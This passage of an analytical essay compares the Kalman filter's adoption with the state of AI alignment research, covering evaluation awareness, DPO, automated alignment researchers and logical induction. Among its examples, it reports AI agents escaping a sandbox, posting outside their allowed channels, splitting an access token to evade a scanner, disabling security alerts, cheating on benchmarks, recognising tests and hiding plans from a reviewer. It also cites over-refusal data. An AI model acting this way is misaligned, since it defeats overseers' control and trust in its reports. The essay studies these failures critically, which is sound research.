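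The length of the delay also depends on which profession is considered. Engineers took up the filter quickly, but mathematicians and statisticians, with a few exceptions, ignored the work that followed from it, according to Still North Books' page for a 1988 textbook. That is weak evidence about two professions, but Pollock's account of the economists is consistent with it. The people who knew the most about least squares were not the first to use its recursive form, perhaps because they rarely had to produce an answer before the next measurement arrived.

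### A case chosen for its success

People discuss the Kalman filter because it succeeded. Many other theories in 1960 may have addressed well-specified problems and come to nothing, and a history that starts with Apollo would leave them out. If so, knowing that a problem is clearly specified would barely help us predict whether a new theory will be useful.

Project Hindsight and TRACES share a weakness because both started with successful technologies and worked backwards. A better study would choose theories when they were published, record how clearly each one's problem was specified, and follow them all for several decades. Ahmadpoor and Jones come closer because they also followed papers forwards. They found that about 80% of research articles cited at least once were connected to a later patent. But some of those connections ran through long chains of other papers, and a patent does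 not prove use.

One reply is that the history of recursive estimation includes failures as well as a success. Gauss, Thiele, Plackett and Swerling had much of the same mathematics but found few users, and economists were slow to adopt Kalman's own version. The theory was roughly the same in these cases as at Ames, but the circumstances differed, so some special quality of the mathematics is less likely to explain everything.

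The reply works for only some claims. Swerling's work on satellites shows that a well-specified problem does not guarantee uptake, and one counterexample is enough to show this, however it was found. The comparison also gives some support to the idea that a clear specification helps, because uptake was slow in the two fields that lacked one. But these are still cases that someone found interesting enough to write about, so neither they nor the filter's success can be used to estimate how often a theory succeeds when its problem is well specified.

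### Did the theory specify the problem?

A further objection is that the navigation problem looks so well specified only because people learned from Kalman's theory to describe it that way. Smith and colleagues could specify the unknowns, dynamics, instruments and error criteria, which match the inputs the filter needs. If the specification came from the theory, it cannot explain why people took up the theory.

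Kailath, an electrical engineer who reviewed the history of filtering, notes that communication engineers usually described a filtering problem by the covariances of the signal and the noise, while control engineers used a state-space model, though the physical problem could be the same. Kalman had spent about ten years studying how the two kinds of description were related. He thought Wiener had been wrong to assume that correlation functions were the right way to describe uncertainty. An engineer who described a lunar flight in Wiener's terms would have had a well-defined problem that was very hard to solve.

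Navigators already knew which quantities made up the state before Kalman's work, since Gauss was estimating six orbital elements in 1809. The MIT study of a Mars probe that preceded Battin's report already dealt with small departures from a planned path.

Kalman contributed to the specification mainly through its treatment of uncertainty. Engineers had to state the covariances of all the errors, so they had to consider both where the spacecraft was and how far to trust that estimate. Without a covariance matrix, Battin could hardly have asked which sighting would reduce the error most.

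Engineers had also not fully settled on an error criterion. They had proposed several, which Potter and Stern compared in 1963, finding that all of them led to the same estimator under the assumption of linearity. Engineers could therefore disagree about what "best" meant and still write the same program. The control theory did not share this property, because its penalties were adjustable.

More than 40 years after Kalman's paper, Wright still found existing definitions of optimal orbit determination unsatisfactory. He proposed eight requirements of his own. Some concern the physics, such as deriving the error models from the forces and instruments, and others are tests, such as checking that the innovations look like random noise. He admitted that nobody had shown mathematically when all eight could be met together, and relied instead on 22 years of successful use. Engineers had been navigating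 spacecraft with these filters throughout that period.

The objection is partly right, because the theory made the problem more precise, and some of that precision came after engineers had started using it. But the parts that mattered most for judging success came earlier. NASA knew which six numbers it wanted and that missing the entry corridor could kill the crew. An engineer could use those facts to compare any two methods, including ones unrelated to Kalman's theory, as Smith and colleagues did with smoothing and pairs of sightings. The theory spread more slowly in econometrics and chemical engineering, where it had to supply much more of the specification.

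## Are alignment's problems specified as clearly as the navigation problem was?

Most of alignment's problems are not specified as clearly as the navigation problem was. AI developers in 2026 can write down much less about their problem than Ames could in 1961, especially about the measurements and the criterion of success. A few narrower alignment problems are stated exactly, but it is less clear how solving them would make a real system safe.

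Suppose a company has trained an AI agent that carries out long tasks by writing code, running programs and using websites. The company wants to know whether the agent will do what its users intend, including in situations nobody has tested.

| Item | Lunar navigation, 1961 | An AI agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown quantity | Six numbers for position and velocity | Behaviour in untested situations, with no agreed units |
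| Laws of change | Gravity | An exact rule for each training step, but no theory of the resulting behaviour |
| Measurements | Angles to known bodies | Test results, usage logs, the agent's written reasoning and its internal activity |
| Error model | Random errors of a stated size, plus possible steady offsets | Mostly unknown, and different for each new model |
| Criterion of success | Small squared error, and arrival inside the entry corridor | Rules for particular kinds of misbehaviour |
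| Independent check | Radio tracking from the ground | Outside assessors and records of real use |
| Cost of a failed trial | 15 minutes of computer time in simulation, possibly the crew's lives in flight | Little in a sealed test, more if the agent gets out, and perhaps a catastrophe with a far more capable system |

### Developers can read the state but not interpret it

In one respect, developers know more than a navigator did, because they can read a neural network's entire state without noise. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. The weights and the text the network has received so far fit the definition of a state because together they determine the probability of every possible next piece of text.

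Developers also know how the weights change, because they program the rule themselves. In the simplest form of training it is

w(k + 1) = w(k) − η g(k)

where w is the list of weights, η sets the size of the step, and g says how the error on the latest training examples changes with each weight.

But a navigator who knew the six numbers could integrate the equations of motion and find how far from the Moon the craft would pass. Nobody can similarly calculate an agent's general behaviour from the weights. A developer can run the network on one text and see what happens, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of only 100 fragments. So developers need a theory that relates behaviour in one case to behaviour in another, as Newton's laws related one point on a trajectory to the next.

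Without such a theory, it is hard to say what a test measures. *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a Fakti.bg article, reports the security company Gray Swan's results on reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task properly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating rates of about 10% for Fable and 30% for Opus on another benchmark. Both results may be right, because the tasks were different. But these rates depend on the tasks as well as the model, whereas a spacecraft has the same position whichever instrument the crew use. On Apollo 9, for example, radar, sextant and ground tracking nearly agreed.

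Alignment also lacks a settled criterion of success. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case in which a user told an agent inside OpenAI not to send messages on Slack. The agent took the order to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. Most people would say the user didn't mean this, but nobody has a formula for determining what a user means.

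Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how capable models may become before safeguards improve. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested using perplexity and other measures to set common benchmarks. A perplexity of 20 means that a model predicting text is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely continuations. Developers can calculate perplexity exactly, and it could help them decide when a limit applies, but it doesn't define how good the monitoring has to be.

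The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether training encouraged models to subvert their safeguards and whether monitors would notice the reasoning behind such attempts. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but it may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

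These assessors are more independent than OpenAI's own staff, but they will largely examine the same models, training data and monitoring records. Ground radar was more independent than this, because an error in Lovell's sextant could not affect it. A "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, is closer to the parked C-5, whose true velocity everyone knew, because researchers know the fault is there and can see whether their instruments detect it. They cannot be sure that an accidental fault would look the same.

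### The case that nobody can state the problem yet

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, long argued that alignment lacked the necessary concepts. In 2018 its director, Nate Soares, described its work as deconfusion, which means making a subject clear enough that people can think about it without lapsing into nonsense. He gave the example that even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides of an equation. Students today can avoid that confusion because later mathematicians developed better concepts.

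Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made a similar argument in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue about flying to the Moon. The characters live in a world with rockets but without Newtonian mechanics. One wants to know how fast to fire a cannonball from a very high mountain so that it keeps circling the Earth. The other doesn't see the point, because nobody plans to reach the Moon by cannon.

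For a real planet without air, the answer is v = √(GM/R), where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass and R the distance from its centre. Near the Earth's surface this gives about 7.9 km/s. Ames had this formula and much more when it worked on NASA's navigation problem in 1959. Yudkowsky's analogy therefore puts alignment where lunar flight was before Newton, more than 250 years earlier. If he is right, a better estimator would help little, because nobody yet knows what it should estimate.

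In 2015, Soares suggested asking what part of a problem would remain unsolved if computing power were unlimited. For navigation, little would remain. With an unlimited computer on board, the crew could have refitted their trajectory to all their sightings whenever they took a new one, and NASA would hardly have needed Kalman's method. An alignment researcher with the same computer could search through every possible program but would still have to specify what to look for.

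In a 2023 essay, Soares complained that AI had stopped being a science. He argued that earlier researchers had tried and failed to explain how thinking works, and that their successors train enormous networks without explaining the result. He also warned that most theories do not work on the first real try. The C-5's Kalman filter supports that warning, since it diverged even though its designers understood the theory well.

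But a field can make progress before its concepts are clear. *PSA*, a forum post about how few people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI, led to a long argument about whether theory or experiment usually comes first. One commenter pointed out that physicists building the first nuclear piles could not derive the necessary reaction rates from theory and had to measure them. Another replied that the physicists already knew a chain reaction would grow once each neutron led, on average, to more than one new neutron. At 1.01 new neutrons each, the number of neutrons doubles in about 70 generations.

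Both commenters have a point, and together they suggest that something less than a complete theory would be enough. The physicists knew which number mattered and what its critical value was, so they could measure how close they were in experiments. Alignment researchers have no such number. MIRI itself lost confidence that its research would succeed in time, and in 2024 it turned mainly to policy and public communication.

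### Parts of the problem with formal statements

Other researchers have tried to isolate a part of alignment that they can state precisely. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described one such problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), another non-profit in Berkeley. They called it eliciting latent knowledge.

In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show after each of its actions. A thief might replace the diamond with something that looks the same on camera. The system's internal calculations may represent the theft even though the picture it predicts looks normal. ARC wanted to train a second program, the reporter, to read those calculations and report truthfully whether the diamond is still there.

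People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Suppose they have 10,000 of these, and the cameras show the truth in all of them. One possible reporter translates what the system has calculated about the diamond. Another works out what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both answer all 10,000 questions correctly, so people cannot use the training error to tell them apart. The two reporters give different answers only when someone makes the cameras show something false, which is when people most need the truth.

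In Kalman's terms, the difference between the reporters is unobservable, like the starting position of a craft whose navigator measures only velocity. ARC looked for training methods that would favour the honest translator, such as penalising reporters that need too much computation. It tested each idea by trying to imagine a plausible system for which the idea would still produce the wrong reporter, and it always found one.

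This gave ARC a clear way to reject a proposal but no equally clear way to accept one. Nobody had formally defined what a neural network "knows", so nobody could prove that a reporter had revealed all of it.

ARC then moved to the more mathematical question of how to estimate a quantity that nobody can calculate exactly. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the way mathematicians guess. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If two numbers that differ by 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about 0.52% of the time. But the two are related, since if one is odd, the other is too. Accounting for this and for similar relations with other divisors raises the estimate to about 0.69%.

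A heuristic estimator would treat the parts of any calculation as independent until someone gave an argument that they were related, and would then revise its estimate. Researchers could apply it to a neural network to estimate the chance of a dangerous output that is too rare to appear in tests. The Kalman filter's covariance equations similarly estimate a spacecraft's navigation error.

In 2025 Eric Neyman of ARC published a precise conjecture related to this work. It concerns reversible circuits that map 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings. An input is a match if both it and its output end in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and in a random circuit each has about one chance in 1,024 of being a match, so the circuit should have around 1,000 matches. Having none is far too unlikely to be an accident. Roughly, the conjecture is that every circuit without a match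 has a short explanation that a computer can check quickly, and that almost no random circuit has an explanation that would pass the same check.

The conjecture is at least as well specified as the navigation problem, because a proof or a disproof would settle it. Its use for alignment is much less certain. Someone would still have to find explanations for networks with billions of weights and decide which outputs are dangerous. A commenter on *PSA* who defends ARC thinks researchers could apply ARC's methods directly to today's language models, but calls the work an ambitious foundational project with a very different balance of risk and reward from incremental research.

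### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to specify a whole task. The method requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier must then prove that the system meets the specification in that world model, or at least that the probability of a violation is below a stated limit.

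Suppose an AI system charges a battery that must stay below 60°C. In its world model, the temperature rises by at most 0.7°C a minute during charging and does not rise otherwise. If the system checks the battery every minute and stops charging whenever it is above 59°C, the temperature can never exceed 59.7°C. This proof depends on the world model being accurate. If a fan fails and the battery warms by 2°C a minute, it can reach 61°C. The Kalman filter's computed covariance also depends on the accuracy of its model.

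The world model does not have to be exact. A cautious engineer can assume that the battery heats faster than it does, just as a navigator can overstate the noise and still get a safe estimate of the error. This works when someone can put an upper limit on the heating rate or the noise. It is much harder to set a useful limit on how an agent with internet access might affect people, companies and other programs, and harder still to define "harm" for all of them.

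Andrew Dickson raised objections of this kind in 2024. He argued that the most serious threats from AI involve physical and social systems too complex to model well enough for a proof. Anthropic also thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible when it sketched, in 2024, how it might argue that a dangerous model was safe.

Of the three components, the verifier seems to have the best prospects in 2026, because AI systems can now write long proofs for software to check. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's latest models, thezvi mentions a claim that someone used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, in the proof-checking language Lean. Even if the claim holds up, better provers will not supply the missing world model or a definition of harm. The approach therefore looks most promising for narrow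 systems such as the battery charger, where engineers can already write both down.

### Fixing failures as they appear

Developers mostly work without a full specification. They test a model, release it to a few people, watch what it does and fix what goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this process for an internal model that could work on a task alone for a very long time.

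Earlier models usually gave up at a restriction, but this one kept trying. In one evaluation, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. It then posted its results on the public site GitHub, although its instructions allowed posting only on Slack. In another case, a scanner stopped it from using an access token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later.

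OpenAI's existing tests had missed such failures. The company paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that examines a whole series of actions instead of one at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though it gives no percentages. It judged the actions they missed to be of low severity. It accepts that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

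Schmidt and colleagues repaired their Twin Otter filter in much the same way, by running old flight data through a modified version. The data were the same on every run, but an AI agent may act differently when put in the same situation again, so OpenAI cannot always tell whether a safeguard worked or the agent happened not to repeat the action.

By September 2026 OpenAI wanted something more systematic, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of how AI researchers have used the idea, defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full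 safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the guidelines: developers should check training tasks for loopholes that reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and run live monitors that can stop training automatically. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi calls the full version a good list to aim for but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is the habit of enumerating risks, presumably because a list covers only the failures that someone has thought of. The C-5's designers started with a list of 67 errors that did not include their most serious mistake.

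Some of the guidelines address problems that are much better specified than alignment. For example, whether a model in training can reach the internet has a definite answer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm and therefore depends heavily on containment during training. The company tests the containment by having its strongest models try to escape. This is a reasonable test as long as the models try as hard as they can.

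The approach also needs failures that people can detect and survive. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. That was expensive, but the company could try again. One commenter on *PSA* argues that people won't be able to try again with a superintelligent system, because they would have to build the thing that kills them to experiment on it. Another, who defends incremental work, expects many of its lessons to carry over to more powerful systems, but sees a real chance that its methods will fail if AI improves very quickly. They disagree mainly about whether small failures will keep appearing before large ones, and past repairs can't settle that.

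### When the system recognises the test

Unlike a sextant used for calibration, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This difference from the navigation problem is the hardest to remove because it affects the measurements that all the other work depends on.

An engineer can use a second instrument to estimate a sextant's steady offset, but the offset in an AI test depends on the model, the test, and the model's prediction of what the tester wants.

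Hsu and Arnesen measured this effect at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). They tested whether six models, working as agents, would respect a safety warning they came across during a long task. They then compared the results with similar situations in real use, which, according to Infobae, came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

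All six models in this study behaved worse in the test than in real use, the opposite of what one might expect if they recognised the test.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Shortfall in the test compared with real use | 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points |
| Cases in which the model wrote that it was in a test, during the test | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| The same, during real use | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| Success in the test overall | 46.1% |
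| Success when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings | 61.3% |
| Success when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions | 22.8% |

The last two rows suggest that a model may fail the test because it thinks a warning is a trick and concludes that it should ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen tested this explanation experimentally. Telling the models the correct purpose of the evaluation raised their success substantially, telling them a wrong purpose lowered it, and telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. This is stronger evidence than the table, because cases in which a model guesses the purpose wrongly may also be harder in other ways. However, the test cases only approximately matched the real cases, and six models from one company are a small sample.

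The effect can also go the other way. peralice put Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut this to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The line was chosen because it had produced the most telling change in earlier tests. The result may still be compatible with the OpenAI study, since mentioning "agent behaviour" also hints at the test's purpose.

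Developers therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, and they do not always know the direction of the error. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic's report on its Mythos 5.2 model for giving little or no estimate of whether evaluation awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and found signs in 43% of them that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%.

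More test runs would not narrow the gap between test and real use, which was at least 10.2 percentage points in the OpenAI study. If a model succeeds in 46.1% of 1,000 independent runs, the standard error is √(0.461 × 0.539/1,000), or about 1.6 points. With 10,000 runs it falls to 0.5 points. As in a diverging filter, the reported error would shrink while the actual error did not.

The obvious remedy is to compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and OpenAI has started to track the gap between the two. Real use plays the part that ground tracking played for Apollo 8. But records of it exist only after people start using a model, and each new model needs its own comparison. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also describes simulating deployment before release. According to Infobae, models can recognize even a simulation based on real conversations from inconsistencies in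 the simulated tools, and stronger models notice these more easily.

Records of use also provide little evidence about rare disasters. If a model behaves well in n independent uses, a developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million uses without a failure, all under conditions like those in which a failure would matter.

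The Indian Express reports that under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers would track how often models recognise tests and block progress when the rate exceeds set thresholds. But recognition is hard to measure because a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing. According to thezvi, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, already did this. If developers counted only written remarks and trained models until these became rare, the models might recognise tests just as often but no longer mention it.

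## Which alignment results have been taken up quickly, and why?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training a language model on people's choices between answers, appeared in May 2023 and had outside users within about five months. Logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical claims, appeared in 2016, and nobody seems to have put it to engineering use yet. DPO solved a problem that developers could already write down and score, whereas logical induction did not. A third result, on AI agents that do alignment research, dates from August 2026 and is too new to show much about uptake, but its experiments show how far a score can diverge from the behaviour it is meant to measure.

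### Training on preferences without a reward model

People often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one. By 2023 developers mostly trained language models on such choices using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that fit people's choices. They then had the language model write new answers and adjusted it so that its answers would score higher.

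The usual rule linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The reinforcement learning stage then maximises

average r − β × (distance between π and π_ref)

where π is the model in training, expressed as the probability it gives each answer, and π_ref is the model before this stage. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those people compared.

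Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, described this procedure as complex and often unstable. They removed both the reward model and the reinforcement learning, starting from a known formula for the model that maximises the expression above:

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is an answer to a given prompt, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can calculate it exactly. But the formula also works in reverse, giving the reward in terms of the model:

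r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. For each pair, with w the preferred answer and l the rejected one, this leaves the loss

−log σ( β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) )

Developers adjust the model to minimize the average loss over all pairs. Suppose β is 0.1. Before training, π equals π_ref, so the formula gives a 50% chance that a person prefers w, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the chance rises to 53.5% and the loss falls to 0.63.

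The choices do not fully determine the rewards. Adding five points to every answer to one prompt would leave all the choices unchanged, so in Kalman's terms that part of the reward is unobservable. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the best model would also stay the same, so this ambiguity does no harm.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on models with up to six billion parameters. The language model GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. When people compared the two methods' summaries, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. These gains are modest, but DPO needed almost no tuning and didn't require the model to generate new answers during training.

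### How developers took up DPO

In October 2023 Hugging Face released Zephyr, a chat model with seven billion parameters trained with DPO. Meta used the method in 2024 for its Llama 3 models, the largest of which had 405 billion parameters, nearly 70 times as many as the largest model in the original tests. Developers could try DPO easily because they already had preference data, including a public set of 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic, and could compare the result with their existing method on the same tests.

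By 2026 DPO was a standard step in training, but often not the last one. *WildTrace* (2026) lists training on example answers, DPO and reinforcement learning as the usual methods. A common form of reinforcement learning is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model answer the same question several times and compares the scores within the group. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are correct and score 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answers then get a weight of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6.

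GRPO suits tasks where a program can check the answer. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DPO does not naturally fit scores from such checks, because it needs pairs of answers. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes finishing a model's training with a version of GRPO, because every task had an unambiguous check and a reward model would only have added noise. But *StatLLaMA* (2026), about a language model for statistics, reports a switch from GRPO to DPO.

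DPO trains a model to fit people's choices, which may differ from what developers want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the method can inherit biases from its data. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over an accurate one 60% of the time, and the two were equally likely before training. With β at 0.1, the best-fitting model gives the flattering answer about 58 times as often as the accurate one, or 98% of the time. RLHF has the same optimum, so DPO made that optimum easier to reach but did not improve it.

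### Ten failures with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to fix failures that researchers could already measure. Anthropic's researchers and fellows had done similar work before. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias.

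Chen and colleagues defined ten failures, each as a specific behaviour. For each one they kept back a test that the agents never saw.

| Failure | Behaviour that lowers the score | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | Pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request in disguise | New kinds of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data or tool output | An agent that uses tools |
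| Power seeking | Covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | Unseen text games |
| Deception | Stating what it knows to be false when under pressure | A new incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Claims that a given source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape the text | Two-person scenes, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Misusing personal information | Cases under EU data protection law |
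| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal | Games that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. For up to 48 hours, five agents at a time searched the literature, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. A separate model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying answers from a stronger model.

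Each failure had three to five visible tests. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore counts as 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 90%, 60% and 0% of the three gaps scores zero, although the ordinary average would be 50%. This stops agents from scoring well by improving on one test and ignoring the rest.

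The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They did better in almost every comparison under Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another.

The methods lowered scores for following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but their samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

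### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. They contributed 30 ideas, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. For example, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

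But the agents had a large advantage because they saw their scores and tried again, while the people submitted each idea once and never saw a result. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the general ability check. The score is a geometric mean, so it can be zero if an idea fails to improve just one test, and someone who could revise the idea might have fixed that.

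The agents' score was also the highest of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a random error of three percentage points, the highest score would typically exceed the true value by about eight points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They also ran the agents 30 times with the human ideas as starting points and 30 times without them, and the two sets of runs did about equally well. That is a fairer test of whether the agents needed these particular ideas, though researchers at frontier laboratories may have better ones.

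The version on Anthropic's blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and describes each fix as judged by an objective benchmark instead of a fallible human. The preprint drops "reliably" from its title, limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and refers only to evaluations chosen in advance. The preprint's wording fits the evidence better because some of the benchmarks rely on another language model's judgement.

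All the uses reported so far are by the researchers themselves. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Trained on only about 2,400 examples, the resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent had used the same kind of audit to choose its method, and the score covers only those ten failures.

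### A higher score without the intended behaviour

Chen and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment with a single visible test for prompt injection. The agents' best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two other prompt injection tests. The negative figure means the model did worse on that test than before training. The model had learned to pass the visible test without becoming generally better at ignoring hidden instructions.

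Chen and colleagues repeated this with jailbreaks, giving each of three teams of agents a different test. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on the first team's test, 24.2% on the second's and 79.2% on the third's. When they gave each team's winning model three tests it had not seen, the average score changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model can also pass a jailbreak test by refusing almost everything, so one test also required models to answer at least 58% of harmless requests. Without this requirement, the methods that made models refuse too much would have looked safer, because they closed 80.1% of the gap while the others closed only 28.6%. One of the rejected models answered just 6% of harmless requests.

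Using several tests reduced the problem but did not remove it. For deception, Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit four methods from different places in the ranking, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher is worse. The untrained model scored 7.5, and the lowest-ranked method scored 8.1 even though its combined test score was positive. A method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7, so ranking above the middle brought no detectable benefit. This might be chance, since only four methods were audited for each of two failures, or the small models may already have been near their limit.

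Of the agents' 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating to raise the score, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier result. Some agents imitated the format of the tests in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Only some alignment research has tests like these. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important tasks have no clear standard for people to check work against, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that nobody notices. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly for this reason.

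### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims before it has had time to prove or refute them. For example, a person who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably say there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

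Garrabrant and colleagues treated probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence of a formal language is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Each day a reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell on day n, using computing time that grows no faster than some power of n.

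A trader's holdings on a given day have a possible value for each way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if, over all days and all such labellings, its possible losses have a fixed limit but its possible gains do not. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader of this kind can exploit.

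Suppose a sentence costs $0.40 and its negation $0.50. A trader who buys both pays $0.90 and holds shares worth $1 whichever is true. If the reasoner kept those prices forever, the trader could repeat the purchase every day and make unlimited profit without risk. The two prices must therefore approach a total of $1, even if nobody proves either sentence.

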